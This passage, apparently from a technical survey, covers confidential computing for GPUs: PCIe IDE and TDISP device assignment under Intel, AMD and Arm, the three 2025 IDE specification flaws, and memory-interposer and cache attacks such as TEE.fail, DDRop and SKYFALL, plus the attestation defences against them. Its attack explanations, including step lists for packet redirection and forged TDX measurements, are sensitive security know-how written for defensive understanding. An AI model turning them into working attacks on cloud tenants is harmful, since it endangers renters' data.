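With an encrypted PCIe link and a locked device interface, the VM could prevent the host from accessing its command queues, and the CPU would no longer have to encrypt every transfer in software.

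### What IDE hides in a packet

IDE uses AES-GCM, as NVIDIA's copy engines do, but applies it to PCIe packets instead of whole buffers. The sending port encrypts a packet's data and adds a 12-byte authentication tag that covers the data and the header. The header stays readable because any switch between the processor and the device needs it to route the packet.

| Part of the packet | Can a tap read it? | Does the receiver notice a change? |
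|---|---|---|
| IDE prefix: stream number, class of packet, a count of earlier writes, the T bit | Yes | Yes |
| Header: type, length, address, sender, request tag | Yes, though an optional mode encrypts part of the address | Yes |
| Data | No | Yes |

Someone tapping an encrypted link may learn more when the device uses direct DMA than when it uses NVIDIA's staging buffers. When all traffic goes through a staging buffer, the addresses on the link show only positions in that buffer. With direct DMA, they show which parts of the VM's memory the device reads, and when. If a job looks up individual records in host memory, the addresses might reveal which records it used. A hypervisor without a tap would see less with direct DMA than it does with staging buffers.

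The T bit marks traffic that belongs to a trusted execution environment. The processor sets it on accesses from a confidential VM and leaves it clear on accesses from the hypervisor. An H100 in confidential mode can't distinguish the two, so it blocks both from its protected memory. A GPU that can rely on the T bit could again let the VM's driver edit page tables through a BAR while blocking the host.

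The extra bytes use some bandwidth. On a PCIe 5.0 link, a write with 256 bytes of data takes about 280 bytes in all. IDE adds a 4-byte prefix and the 12-byte tag, which brings the total to about 296 bytes and lowers the maximum data rate by about 5%. The ports can share one tag among up to eight packets, which reduces the loss to about 2%.

### Counters against replay and reordering

An attacker with an interposer on the link could also try to replay, delay or delete packets. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, gives the example of an attacker who reorders a read and a write to the same location, so that the read returns a stale value.

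PCIe can't use a single message counter to catch replayed packets, because its rules let some kinds of packet overtake others. IDE therefore divides traffic into three sub-streams: writes, which need no reply; reads and other requests that do need one; and the replies. Each sub-stream has its own key and counter in each direction, so a stream has six keys. A replayed packet then fails its check, as it does in NVIDIA's scheme.

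The remaining attack is reordering between sub-streams. A read must never overtake an earlier write, and Cadence describes counters for enforcing this. Suppose the VM sends the GPU two writes and then a read whose prefix contains the number 2. If the attacker holds back the second write, the GPU has received only one write when the read arrives, so it detects the missing write. It then treats the stream as insecure and drops whatever comes after.

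### Link streams and selective streams

IDE can protect one hop or the whole route. A link stream runs between two directly connected ports. If a switch is between the processor and the GPU, it decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next hop, so anyone who controls the switch can read the data. A selective stream runs from the processor's port to the device's port, and the switches forward the ciphertext without having the keys.

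TDX Connect, Intel's version of trusted device access, uses selective streams to keep switches outside the trust boundary (Intel, 2025, *TDX Connect Architecture Specification*). This matters for large GPU servers, which often have PCIe switches between the processors and the GPUs.

A selective stream also blocks one of the attacks on addresses, in which the host reconfigures a bridge to send packets for the renter's GPU to another card. That card doesn't have the keys to read the packets or to produce an acceptable reply.

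### The two security managers

TDISP is meant to stop the host from changing the device's settings, which encrypting the link doesn't prevent. It applies to a device interface, the unit that a host assigns to a VM. An interface can be a whole GPU or one of several virtual devices on a card with SR-IOV.

Two components enforce the rules. The TEE security manager (TSM) runs on the host's processor, outside the hypervisor's control, and the device security manager (DSM) is part of the device. They communicate over an encrypted SPDM session. The hypervisor carries their messages and still decides which VM gets which interface, but it can't read or alter the messages.

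The DSM keeps each interface in one of four states:

| State | What it is for | What the interface does |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The hypervisor sets the BARs and other options | Rejects memory requests from confidential VMs, and should hold no secrets |
| Locked | The VM inspects the device before accepting it | Keeps its settings fixed |
| Running | Normal work | Exchanges data with the VM's private memory |
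| Error | Something changed that shouldn't have | Rejects the VM's memory requests and must not expose its data |

Under TDISP, the hypervisor may be able to move a BAR while the interface is locked or running, whereas HIX made the processor block such a change. If the BAR moves, the DSM detects the change and puts the interface into the error state. This stops the renter's job, which the host could have done anyway, but reveals nothing to the host. Before the interface can be used again, the TSM and DSM must return it to the unlocked state and repeat the whole procedure.

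The TDISP lock covers only the renter's own interface. In the Mior attack on AMD's processors, the host placed a different card's window over main memory. TDISP on the renter's GPU would not detect this, because the GPU's settings do not change.

### One assignment, from power-on to the first DMA

Intel's specification describes the sequence for TDX Connect, in which the TDX module acts as the TSM. The main steps are as follows:

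1. The hypervisor enables TDX Connect for an IOMMU and the part of the processor where its PCIe links begin. From then on, only the TDX module can write certain IOMMU registers and the port's encryption settings.
2. The TDX module opens an SPDM session with the GPU's DSM. The hypervisor delivers the messages through a mailbox in the GPU.
3. The module collects the GPU's certificates and measurements. It then sends the DSM the IDE keys over the same session, and the selective stream starts.
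4. The hypervisor sets the interface's BARs and other options, and asks the module to lock it.
5. The DSM checks the options, locks them and replies with a random number.
6. The hypervisor passes the device's certificates, measurements and interface report to the VM. The TDX module gives the VM a way to detect any changes to them.
7. The VM decides whether to trust the device. If it does, the module maps the GPU's registers into the VM and the VM's private memory into a separate set of IOMMU tables that the hypervisor can't write.
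8. The module sends a start message that repeats the random number from step 5, and the DSM switches the interface to the running state.

The random number prevents the hypervisor from changing the interface unnoticed while the VM is reading the report. The hypervisor could have the interface unlocked, change a BAR and have it locked again, but the second lock would produce a different number, so a start message with the first number would fail. Cadence lists such a mismatch among the conditions that produce a TDISP error.

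The GPU can now read its first buffer from private memory. The VM's driver puts a command and its data in ordinary private pages and writes to the doorbell. The processor sets the T bit on this write, encrypts it and sends it to the GPU. The GPU responds with a DMA read that also has the T bit set. The processor's port checks the authentication tag, the IOMMU looks up the address in the trusted tables, and the memory controller decrypts the data with the VM's key. The port then re-encrypts the data with the IDE key and sends it to the GPU. The data is in plaintext only inside the processor and GPU packages, and no software encrypts it.

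### Checking the register windows

The interface report lists the ranges of device registers and memory that the VM is about to use. The VM needs this list because the hypervisor controls where those ranges appear in the VM's address space.

Suppose a GPU's register window has four pages, numbered 0 to 3, with the doorbell on page 2. The VM's driver should reach them through VM pages 40 to 43, but the hypervisor maps VM page 42 to device page 1. Whenever the driver tries to ring the doorbell, it writes to a register on device page 1 instead.

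Before using page 42, the VM therefore tells the TSM that it expects device page 2 at that address. The TSM compares this with the real mapping and refuses if they differ. TDX Connect's metadata table for MMIO pages does for device registers much of what AMD's reverse map table does for memory. The addresses in the report are all shifted by the same offset, so the VM can check the layout without learning where the windows are in the host's address space.

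The VM's software also has to check that the device's settings are safe, because a correct report only proves that the settings were reported accurately. If they leave a register range open to the host, the software needs information about whether that range is harmless. For a GPU, that information has to come from the manufacturer, which hasn't explained even the registers that remain readable on an H100.

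### Intel, AMD and Arm

The three processor makers use the same standards on the device's side, so one GPU could in principle work with all of them. They differ in who plays the TSM:

| Scheme | Security manager on the host | What limits the device's DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | The TDX module | Trusted IOMMU tables that the module controls |
| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware on the Platform Security Processor (PSP) | The IOMMU and the reverse map table |
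| Arm RME-DA | The Realm Management Monitor, which manages Arm's confidential VMs | Arm's version of the IOMMU, which checks a table of who may use each page |

Asad and colleagues explain that in AMD's design, Trusted I/O lets the IOMMU give a device access to a VM's private memory once the device has passed attestation. Systems without Trusted I/O still use staging buffers.

AMD also leaves more of the set-up to the host. In the notes to a Linux patch, Williams (2025) explains that TDX Connect itself sets up the encryption registers of the processor's port, while SEV-TIO relies on the host's system software to do it. AMD's approach can be safe if the hardware refuses to send trusted packets outside the encrypted stream, or if the PSP checks the registers before relying on them. The Fabricked attack exploited a similar division of work inside the processor, but nobody has shown that SEV-TIO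 has such a flaw.

ACAI, a research design published at USENIX Security in 2024, was a precursor to Arm's approach. Arm's confidential computing architecture already checked the CPU's memory accesses against a table of who may use each page. ACAI applied the same restrictions to accelerators, so that a GPU could reach the memory of the confidential VM it belonged to but not that of any other. According to Wang and colleagues, ACAI relies on the Realm Management Monitor and the firmware beneath it on the CPU, and on IDE circuits and a hardware root of trust in the accelerator. The accelerator has no security controller, so software on the CPU must do the work that a DSM does in the commercial schemes.

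### What joins the trusted computing base

Intel's *TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023) explains that accepting a single device interface brings the device's entire DSM into the VM's trusted computing base. If several tenants share a GPU through SR-IOV, a flaw in its DSM could affect them all. Accepting the DSM requires little additional trust from a renter who already uses NVIDIA's confidential mode, because that mode also depends on the GPU's closed firmware.

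The change on the CPU is larger. The TDX module has to run SPDM sessions, manage IDE keys and operate the state machine, and every confidential VM on the machine trusts it. Some of this code processes messages from devices that nobody has verified yet. In NVIDIA's current design, a driver inside one VM does the same job, so a malicious device that exploited a flaw in the driver would gain control of that VM, whereas a similar flaw in the TDX module could expose every tenant.

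Intel seems to have considered keeping this code separate. The table of contents in an earlier edition of its specification lists a "TEE-IO provisioning agent", a dedicated confidential VM, in the section on SPDM. In the 2025 edition, the TDX module sets up the SPDM session itself.

On AMD's processors, the PSP does the extra work, and all four ETH Zurich attacks centred on it. In BreakFAST, the hypervisor's devices could read only ciphertext from a VM's memory. With SEV-TIO, the memory controller decrypts data for a trusted device. An attacker who could make the PSP or the IOMMU treat a hostile device as trusted might therefore read plaintext directly. This is an inference from the two designs, and no one has demonstrated such an attack.

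Direct access also removes a barrier between the VM and its own GPU. Once the VM has accepted the GPU under TDISP, the GPU can reach the VM's private memory as well as the shared buffers. A program on the GPU that took over the firmware could then read the VM's keys, unless the VM restricted the GPU's DMA with its own virtual IOMMU. The risk is greatest where several users share one VM and run their own code on its GPU.

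### Three flaws in the standard

On 9 December 2025, the PCI-SIG disclosed three weaknesses in the specifications themselves, found by Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma of Intel. In each case, the receiver misinterprets a genuine packet because of when it arrives, but the encryption is not broken.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes the first vulnerability, Forbidden IDE Reordering, as a missing integrity check at the receiving port. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* adds that reads could overtake writes "in certain circumstances". The counters in the IDE prefix are meant to prevent this reordering, so their protection was incomplete. A VM or GPU could read an old value and act on it, for example by treating a buffer as ready before the new data had arrived.

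Completion Timeout Redirection exploits the request tags that match replies to reads. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) gives the clearest account of it: after a timeout, two requests can end up with the same tag, and a reply can reach the wrong security context. An attack might go like this:

1. A GPU reads some of VM A's memory, using request tag 12.
2. The attacker holds back the reply until the GPU stops waiting.
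3. The GPU reuses tag 12 for a read on behalf of VM B.
4. The attacker releases the old reply. Its authentication tag is valid and its counter is still the next one the GPU expects, so the GPU gives VM A's data to VM B.

The third flaw, Delayed Posted Redirection, can occur when an interface is reassigned from one VM to another. Suppose the attacker delays one of VM A's writes to a GPU interface, and the hypervisor then reassigns the interface to VM B. If the two ports still use the same keys, the old write passes its check and takes effect in VM B's session. TDISP's stop message tells the device to finish or discard its outstanding traffic, but a device can't discard a packet that the attacker is still holding on the link. AMD attributes the flaw to insufficient guidance on changing keys and flushing the stream.

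| Flaw | CVE number | Where Intel places the fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden IDE Reordering | CVE-2025-9612 | IDE | A change to the specification, which Intel calls IDE Escort |
| Completion Timeout Redirection | CVE-2025-9613 | TDISP | New guidance for implementers |
| Delayed Posted Redirection | CVE-2025-9614 | TDISP | New guidance for implementers, and a newer TDX module as an extra precaution |

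All three vulnerabilities have low severity scores, at 1.8 out of 10 on the current scale and 3.0 on the older one. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the machine's PCIe interface. That requirement justifies a low score for most computers, but not for a confidential VM, because IDE exists to protect against someone who has that access. The Hacker News also quotes the PCI-SIG's warning that an adversary could "breach isolation between trusted execution environments".

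An attacker may not need physical access to the hardware. In its advisory on Xeon 6 processors, Intel (2025) scores all three vulnerabilities for a privileged software attacker who can carry out a highly complex attack, which fits a hostile hypervisor better than a technician with an interposer.

A renter with exclusive use of a GPU is probably less at risk from the last two flaws than one who shares a card, since both flaws depend on a change of context. But exclusive use doesn't rule them out, because the host may keep its own management interface on the card.

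Intel's Xeon 6 server processors with performance cores are affected, and AMD described its EPYC 9005 server processors as possibly affected. CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected but gives no reason. NVIDIA's devices may handle the cases correctly, or its products may simply not have used IDE in a way that exposed them. On the day of publication, CERT/CC listed Arm and the large cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as "unknown".

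The change that addresses reordering will be in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCIe specification, and makers of older PCIe 5 hardware can adopt it too. CERT/CC expects the fixes to arrive as both firmware and hardware updates, and warns that operating systems and applications may not detect the attacks because IDE works below them. A renter therefore can't easily use software to test for the flaws, and depends on the processor and device makers to fix them.

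### What is available in late 2026

The flaws became known before many customers could use the technology. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, still describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". TDISP needs support in the processor, its firmware, the hypervisor, the device and the VM's driver, and that support has arrived at different times.

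Intel announced hardware support for TDX Connect on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, but noted that customers would have to wait for PCIe devices and host software to support it. In December 2025, Intel expected the first production release of TDX Connect to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Two months later, the document that defines how a VM and the hypervisor communicate about TDX Connect devices was still a draft. Intel (2026) lists device attestation and updates to a device while it is in use among the document's contents. Such updates are a concern for a renter, who needs to know whether the firmware is still the version that passed attestation.

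AMD was at a similar stage. Its *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) had reached revision 0.91 by July 2025. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 on a server with an earlier generation of AMD processor, where Trusted I/O was disabled or unavailable.

Linux support has come in stages. The patch *PCI/IDE: Add IDE establishment helpers* (Williams, 2025) provides common code for setting up an encrypted stream in the registers of both ports, and leaves loading the keys to separate drivers for each processor maker's security manager. The kernel's basic support for link encryption and device authentication arrived in version 6.19, with AMD's SEV-TIO as its first user. A renter also needs the VM's kernel to be able to inspect a device, accept it and use private memory for its DMA.

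The GPU's driver also has to change, and NVIDIA's driver 590 still uses staging buffers. The renter of a confidential GPU should therefore assume that their data passes through staging buffers, even on a processor that supports TDX Connect or SEV-TIO, unless the provider can show otherwise. The attestation evidence should show which mode is in use, because TDISP gives the VM an interface report and a locked configuration, which the older mode lacks.

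### How much speed there is to gain

The likely gain from direct DMA depends on how much data a job moves between the VM and the device. Sommer and colleagues measured the loss for fast solid-state drives, whose data also has to pass through shared memory. Without disk encryption, block reads reached 13.41 GB/s in an ordinary VM and 6.56 GB/s in a confidential one. They blame the loss mainly on the staging buffers, which add at least two copies to every operation. If direct DMA removed the whole loss, reads would run about twice as fast.

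A GPU could gain more, because today the CPU also has to encrypt everything it sends. Sommer and colleagues measured AES-256-GCM at 4.22 GB/s in a confidential VM, with data in 4 KB blocks. If that is the speed of one core, it would take about 13 cores to match the 55 GB/s at which an H100 can receive unencrypted data. With IDE, the ports do the encryption. Even after losing 2 to 5% of its bandwidth to IDE's extra bytes, a protected link could carry several times the 5.8 to 10 GB/s that NVIDIA's software encryption has reached.

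Faster copying would help most with models too big for the GPU's memory. It would hardly help a chatbot whose model fits on the GPU, though a simpler way to submit commands might.

Trusted I/O won't replace all software encryption. Sommer and colleagues point out that TDISP protects data on its way to a device but not data at rest. A VM that loads a model's weights from the host's disks still has to decrypt them and check that the host hasn't substituted an older copy.

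## Attacks on the confidential VM's own memory

A GPU in confidential mode accepts work from whoever controls the confidential VM that owns it, so anyone who breaks into that VM's memory also gets past the GPU's protection.

The misrouting attacks on AMD's processors got into this memory through the chip's internal network. An attacker can also get in by fitting a small circuit board under a memory module, or by collecting data left behind in a processor core. What the attacker gains depends on whether the method allows only reading or also writing:

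| In the VM's memory | An attacker who can read it | An attacker who can also change it |
|---|---|---|
| Session keys and message counters | Decrypts recorded traffic between the VM and the GPU | Makes the VM use the same counter value twice |
| The GPU driver | Learns little that NVIDIA hasn't published | Runs its own work on the renter's GPU |
| Weights, GPU code and prompts before transfer | Copies them | Makes the GPU compute on false data |
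| Results after transfer | Copies them | Gives the user false answers |

An attacker who can forge attestation reports can have the model's key sent to a VM the attacker controls, without attacking the renter's VM.

### Identical data gives identical ciphertext

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory with AES in a mode that mixes in the address. For a 16-byte block of data P, the ciphertext C is:

C = AES(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

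K is the memory key, and T is a value that depends only on the address and a key. The same data therefore produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But *TEE Anchor* explains that writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, which is called deterministic encryption.

Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer in one block of memory and updates it four times:

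| Write | Data | Ciphertext in the memory chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 8F1C… |
| 2 | Yes | 3A77… |
| 3 | No | 8F1C… |
| 4 | No | 8F1C… |

Someone who sees only the last column can tell that writes 1, 3 and 4 stored the same value. If that person also knows that the answer started as "no", they can work out the rest without the key.

This works when a block has few possible values. If one byte varies and the other fifteen are fixed, there are only 256 possible ciphertexts, and an attacker could learn which value each one represents. A random 16-byte key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so its ciphertext reveals nothing by itself, but calculations that use the key can expose it. Signing code often uses a few bits of the key to choose one of a few precomputed values, then copies that value to the same place in memory each time. An attacker who can tell these ciphertexts apart can recover the key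 a few bits at a time. Model weights are probably safer, because a block of eight 16-bit weights will seldom repeat.

Wilke, in a 2025 dissertation, explains that SGX and TDX stop hostile software from reading or writing the ciphertext, while SEV-SNP stops only the writing. AMD's newer processors add ciphertext hiding, which stops the reading too. These protections don't apply to an attacker who taps the memory module.

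### Old data still decrypts

Server memory encryption also doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't check whether the data it reads is the latest version. Suppose the VM encrypts a prompt for the GPU as message 41 and then updates its counter from 41 to 42. If that write never reaches the memory chip, or an attacker restores the old ciphertext, the processor later reads the old block and correctly decrypts it to 41.

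The VM would then encrypt the next prompt as message 41 too. The GPU would reject it, but the host would already have two messages encrypted with the same mask and could compute the exclusive-or of the two prompts. The attack would work only if the counter left the processor's caches, and nobody appears to have tried it on a GPU session.

An authentication tag on each block wouldn't catch the old copy, because the attacker could restore the old tag with it. The processor would also need to count its writes to each block and keep the counts where the attacker couldn't restore old ones.

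### Four memory interposers

An adversary can exploit one or both of these gaps with a memory interposer placed in the memory slot. All four attacks below need control of the host's software, which the adversary already has, and one visit to the machine.

| Attack | Memory type and cost | What it broke | What the researchers did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4, about $1,000 | SGX attestation | Changes to memory, or an attack on a confidential VM |
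| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4, under $50 | SGX memory and SEV-SNP attestation | An attack on TDX or on DDR5 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5, under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation, and keys inside an SEV-SNP VM | Changes to memory, or forged AMD reports |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5, $159 in parts | Integrity of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP memory, and TDX attestation | Forged AMD reports, or reading another VM in TDX's stronger integrity mode |

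WireTap is a passive attack. According to Intel, it recorded the ciphertext of data with few possible values and built a dictionary mapping ciphertext to plaintext. This was enough to forge SGX attestation.

Battering RAM also changes what the processor reads. It makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can save the ciphertext from a protected address and restore it later. Wilke described an earlier form of this attack, which could forge SEV-SNP attestation reports after someone with brief access to the memory modules set up the duplicate addresses in advance. Processors can check for duplicate addresses at startup, but Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that Battering RAM creates its duplicates after those checks have finished. Its interposer costs about a twentieth as much as WireTap's because it needs no equipment for recording traffic.

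In practice, both attacks were limited to DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. Intel linked them to its third-generation Xeon processors, and newer servers use DDR5.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the passive attack to DDR5 memory. Earlier research had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. Theirs cost under $1,000 because they used an outdated logic analyser (a device that records digital signals) and other second-hand parts, along with tweezers and an ordinary soldering iron. An attacker could do the soldering beforehand to reduce the time needed at the target machine.

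TDX needs at least eight memory modules, which provide sixteen channels, and the interposer can monitor only one. The attacker therefore has to use its control of the operating system to get the data it wants onto that channel. The researchers also had to slow the memory down, which a careful administrator might notice.

Their main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. Each machine has one, and it certifies the keys that sign the machine's SGX and TDX reports. An SGX enclave handles this key, so its secrecy depends on the same deterministic encryption as everything else in memory. The researchers recovered it from the traffic of a single signing operation on a fully patched machine whose Intel attestation status was "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

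Phala, the company behind one of the benchmarks of confidential GPUs, also makes dstack, a development kit for running software in TDX. Chuang and colleagues then attacked two applications built on dstack. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other is a front end for language models. They forged the TDX report and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer. Both applications passed NVIDIA's check even though their work ran without protection.

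This attack broke the link between the GPU's report and the VM's. The GPU's certificate chain remained intact, and the borrowed GPU report was genuine. But the link depends on the VM's report also being genuine, and the attacker could forge that report. NVIDIA therefore can't repair this alone, however well it protects its keys.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library inside a confidential VM, even with ciphertext hiding switched on. The library's code was "constant-time", meaning its running time doesn't depend on the key. This protects the key from an attacker who measures running time, but not from one who can compare ciphertexts. A stolen signing key could be useful for the relay attacks on attested TLS, which need the server's private key.

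The researchers didn't report forging an AMD attestation report. A likely reason is that AMD's security processor signs its reports itself, whereas SGX and TDX, according to *TEE Anchor*, hold the attestation key in main memory.

### DDRop and the missing writes

De Meulemeester and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Battering RAM, built the first interposer that can interfere with DDR5 memory while it runs at full speed. DDR5's new command format makes duplicate addresses impractical, so their attack, DDRop, instead causes an error that makes the memory module discard a write, leaving the old data in place. It also hides the module's error report from the processor. The parts cost $159 per system when building ten, excluding assembly and research. The team has published the designs and firmware, so others won't have to repeat the research.

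The researchers used this to bypass the private page tables on Intel TDX. The TDX module clears each new page table before use by writing empty entries to it. If those writes disappear, the table keeps the memory's previous contents, which the attacker can arrange to decrypt into entries of its choice. An attacker-controlled VM can then reach any physical address in the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe this step as completely deterministic.

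In the first of two attacks, the attacker's VM overwrites a victim VM's control data, including the flag that permits debugging. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so the overwritten data decrypts to random bits, and the debug flag is on half of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext through the debug interface and restore the control data's original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation shows no change.

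In the second, the attacker starts a VM running the attacker's own software and replaces its launch measurement with that of a legitimate VM. This does not depend on chance, because the attacker's VM has the right key for its own control data. The TDX module then issues a valid report containing the false measurement.

TDX has two integrity settings. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the team read a victim's memory and turned on its debug flag only in the default setting, logical integrity. The optional setting, cryptographic integrity, detects data written under another VM's key, but it doesn't stop the forged measurement because the attacker uses only its own key for that. A renter who insists on cryptographic integrity therefore gains some protection for a VM that is already running, but could still send the model's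 key to the wrong VM.

The researchers showed that an attacker can make a VM on AMD keep using stale data of the attacker's choice. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software because it relies on the functions a hypervisor normally uses to move protected memory.

### SKYFALL: a leak with no visit

*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, needs only control of the hypervisor. Memory encryption can't stop this kind of attack because data inside a processor core is unencrypted.

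Each core has a small cache with several possible places for any piece of data. To save time, AMD's processors predict the right place from a short hash of the address and check the full address afterwards. Different addresses can share a hash, so the core may briefly work with somebody else's data. Although the core discards the result, the timing of later instructions can reveal what the data was. AMD disclosed the first flaws of this type, Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025.

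The team discovered that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses and for addresses internal to the chip. An attacker's ordinary address can therefore match one that software should never be able to reach. According to The Hacker News, the team used this on SEV-SNP by having the hypervisor deliberately make a VM fail to start. By then the processor has loaded part of the VM's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual clean-up, so the hypervisor can recover the VM's register values.

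The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way from a test VM whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was in the registers. They suggest that a real attacker could reach the same moment with SEV-Step, an existing technique for running a VM a step at a time, but they didn't carry out that version in full.

A VM with a GPU might be a better target than one with an encrypted disk. In NVIDIA's current design, the CPU encrypts everything it sends to the GPU, so the session keys pass through the CPU's registers with every prompt. No one has demonstrated an attack on those keys, and such an attack would depend on the same precise timing.

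AMD's microcode for SKYFALL is dated 12 August 2026, and the company planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November. Intel's customers also have patches to install. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that the more than 200 flaws Intel and AMD disclosed in November include critical ones in Intel's TDX software. There have also been several kinds of software-only attack on AMD. In one, *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues changed a confidential VM's stack pointer, the register that marks where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses.

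### Whether the provider counts as an attacker

Chip makers patch the software attacks but not the physical ones. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on TEE.fail. Kovacs reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to a feature of some Xeons that encrypts memory under several keys. Separate keys help because data moved from one VM's memory to another's decrypts to noise, but DDRop needed only noise to turn on a debug flag.

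Intel and AMD exclude only some physical attacks from their threat models. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption is meant to defeat someone who chills the memory chips or takes them away to analyse. The companies exclude attacks that use a device on the memory bus of a running machine, so their products don't protect against a technician who attaches one.

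De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is also supposed to protect data from the cloud provider. They list the people who could install an interposer: data-centre staff and contractors, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, and authorities with the legal power to demand access. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain services, many of which let anyone join with a machine at home if it presents a valid report. In that setting, the design is supposed to stop attacks by the machine's owner.

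The vendors' position relies on an economic argument that Rezabek and colleagues make explicitly. A large cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This argument is reasonable for the company as a whole, but weaker for one bribed employee, a small GPU rental firm with little reputation to lose, or a provider under a court order. It also assumes that someone would discover the tampering, but a DDRop attacker can restore the victim's memory and leave its attestation unchanged.

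### Encryption with counters

Stronger memory encryption, which Intel once sold, would close both gaps. SGX on Intel's desktop and laptop processors changed the encryption with every write, so the same data at the same address gave a different ciphertext each time. It also protected against replay. Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor*. Chuang and colleagues attribute the change to memory size, because the older scheme could protect only up to 512 MB and servers needed 1 TB.

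The overhead comes from storing and checking the counters. Traditional counters and tags would take up about 200 GB on a server with 1 TB of memory. The processor must also protect the counters from replay, which it does with a tree of hashes whose root stays inside the chip. If each node covers eight nodes below it, the tree needs 8 levels for 512 MB of memory and 12 for 1 TB. With 1 TB, a read that finds none of the needed nodes in the cache takes 12 extra steps.

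A renter of accelerators might accept this more readily than other customers, because most of the computation takes place in the GPU's own memory. A processor could also use counters to protect only a small region that holds the session keys, message counters and attestation data, but prompts and weights elsewhere would still have no freshness protection.

Either way, the fix requires new processors. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine, so today's servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run. Better encryption would not stop SKYFALL, because the renter would still have to trust the processor's firmware and cores.

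### Proof of where the machine is

If the hardware can't resist an interposer, the renter can at least try to find out who could install one. *Proof of Cloud* proposes using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to add the machine's location to its attestation. A TPM is a security chip, separate from the processor's confidential-computing hardware, that records what software a machine started and signs the record. Cloud providers can also offer virtual TPMs. In this scheme, the provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres.

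The renter then receives two signed records, one from the confidential VM and one from the TPM, and checks that they describe the same start-up. Without that check, an attacker could combine a VM record from a machine at home with a TPM record from a real data centre. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on TDX machines in Google's cloud, and proved in a mathematical model that it works even if the host's software is hostile. The system doesn't yet support SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that TDX uses to record software loaded after the VM starts.

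The renter's trusted computing base grows to include the provider's physical security, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge, and the TPM. *TEE Anchor* cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack that undermined TPM attestation without physical access. Even if the TPM check fails, the renter is no worse off than with ordinary attestation.

### Endorsement by the owner

*TEE Anchor* uses the processor's unique identifier instead of the TPM. This identifier appears in the processor's attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing the identifier, and the renter checks that it matches the one from the processor. On TDX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, while a signature from a physical TPM takes around 550 milliseconds.

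Checking that a trustworthy organisation has endorsed the processor stops a TEE.fail attacker who works at home. The attacker can sign any report with the stolen key, but Intel's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from, which no trustworthy organisation has endorsed. An organisation has to revoke its own certificate for a machine when it sells or scraps it, or the new owner could extract a key that still counts as endorsed.

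The chip makers have versions of their own:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Works with | What the renter trusts besides the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, with a signing key for each registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | AMD's key service and the provider |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | SGX and TDX | The owner |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The provider, through its TPMs | TDX so far | The provider and the TPM |
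| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with Arm CCA tested only in emulation | The organisation |

Chuang and colleagues report that, since TEE.fail, blockchain services have started to check locations or accept only listed processors. This is a large improvement for them because it replaces thousands of unknown owners with a few companies that have guards and locked doors.

A renter who distrusts the operator gains much less from these checks. If one of the provider's technicians installs a DDRop board in an endorsed server, the processor's identifier stays the same, the owner's certificate remains valid, and all the checks still pass.

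## Protecting accelerators that lack security hardware

Many accelerators have no confidential mode, so they can't decrypt what arrives over PCIe or keep the host out of their memory. Most cloud providers still depend on such devices, according to Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), who propose a way to protect them in *ccAI*. (Chenxu Wang is a lead author of both this paper and the survey of 51 designs.)

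Researchers have tried four substitutes for the missing hardware: a trusted box on the PCIe path, a small hypervisor, a check of GPU programs before they run, and a timed test on the GPU itself.

### HETEE: a separate computer in front of the accelerators

HETEE puts ordinary accelerators in a tamper-resistant box with PCIe switches and a security controller. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019), a different team from those behind Hermes and the PixelVault study, describe it in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*. The controller is a separate computer with its own operating system, GPU driver and copy of CUDA. It also programs the switches to control which accelerators are visible to the host.

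A protected job goes through these steps:

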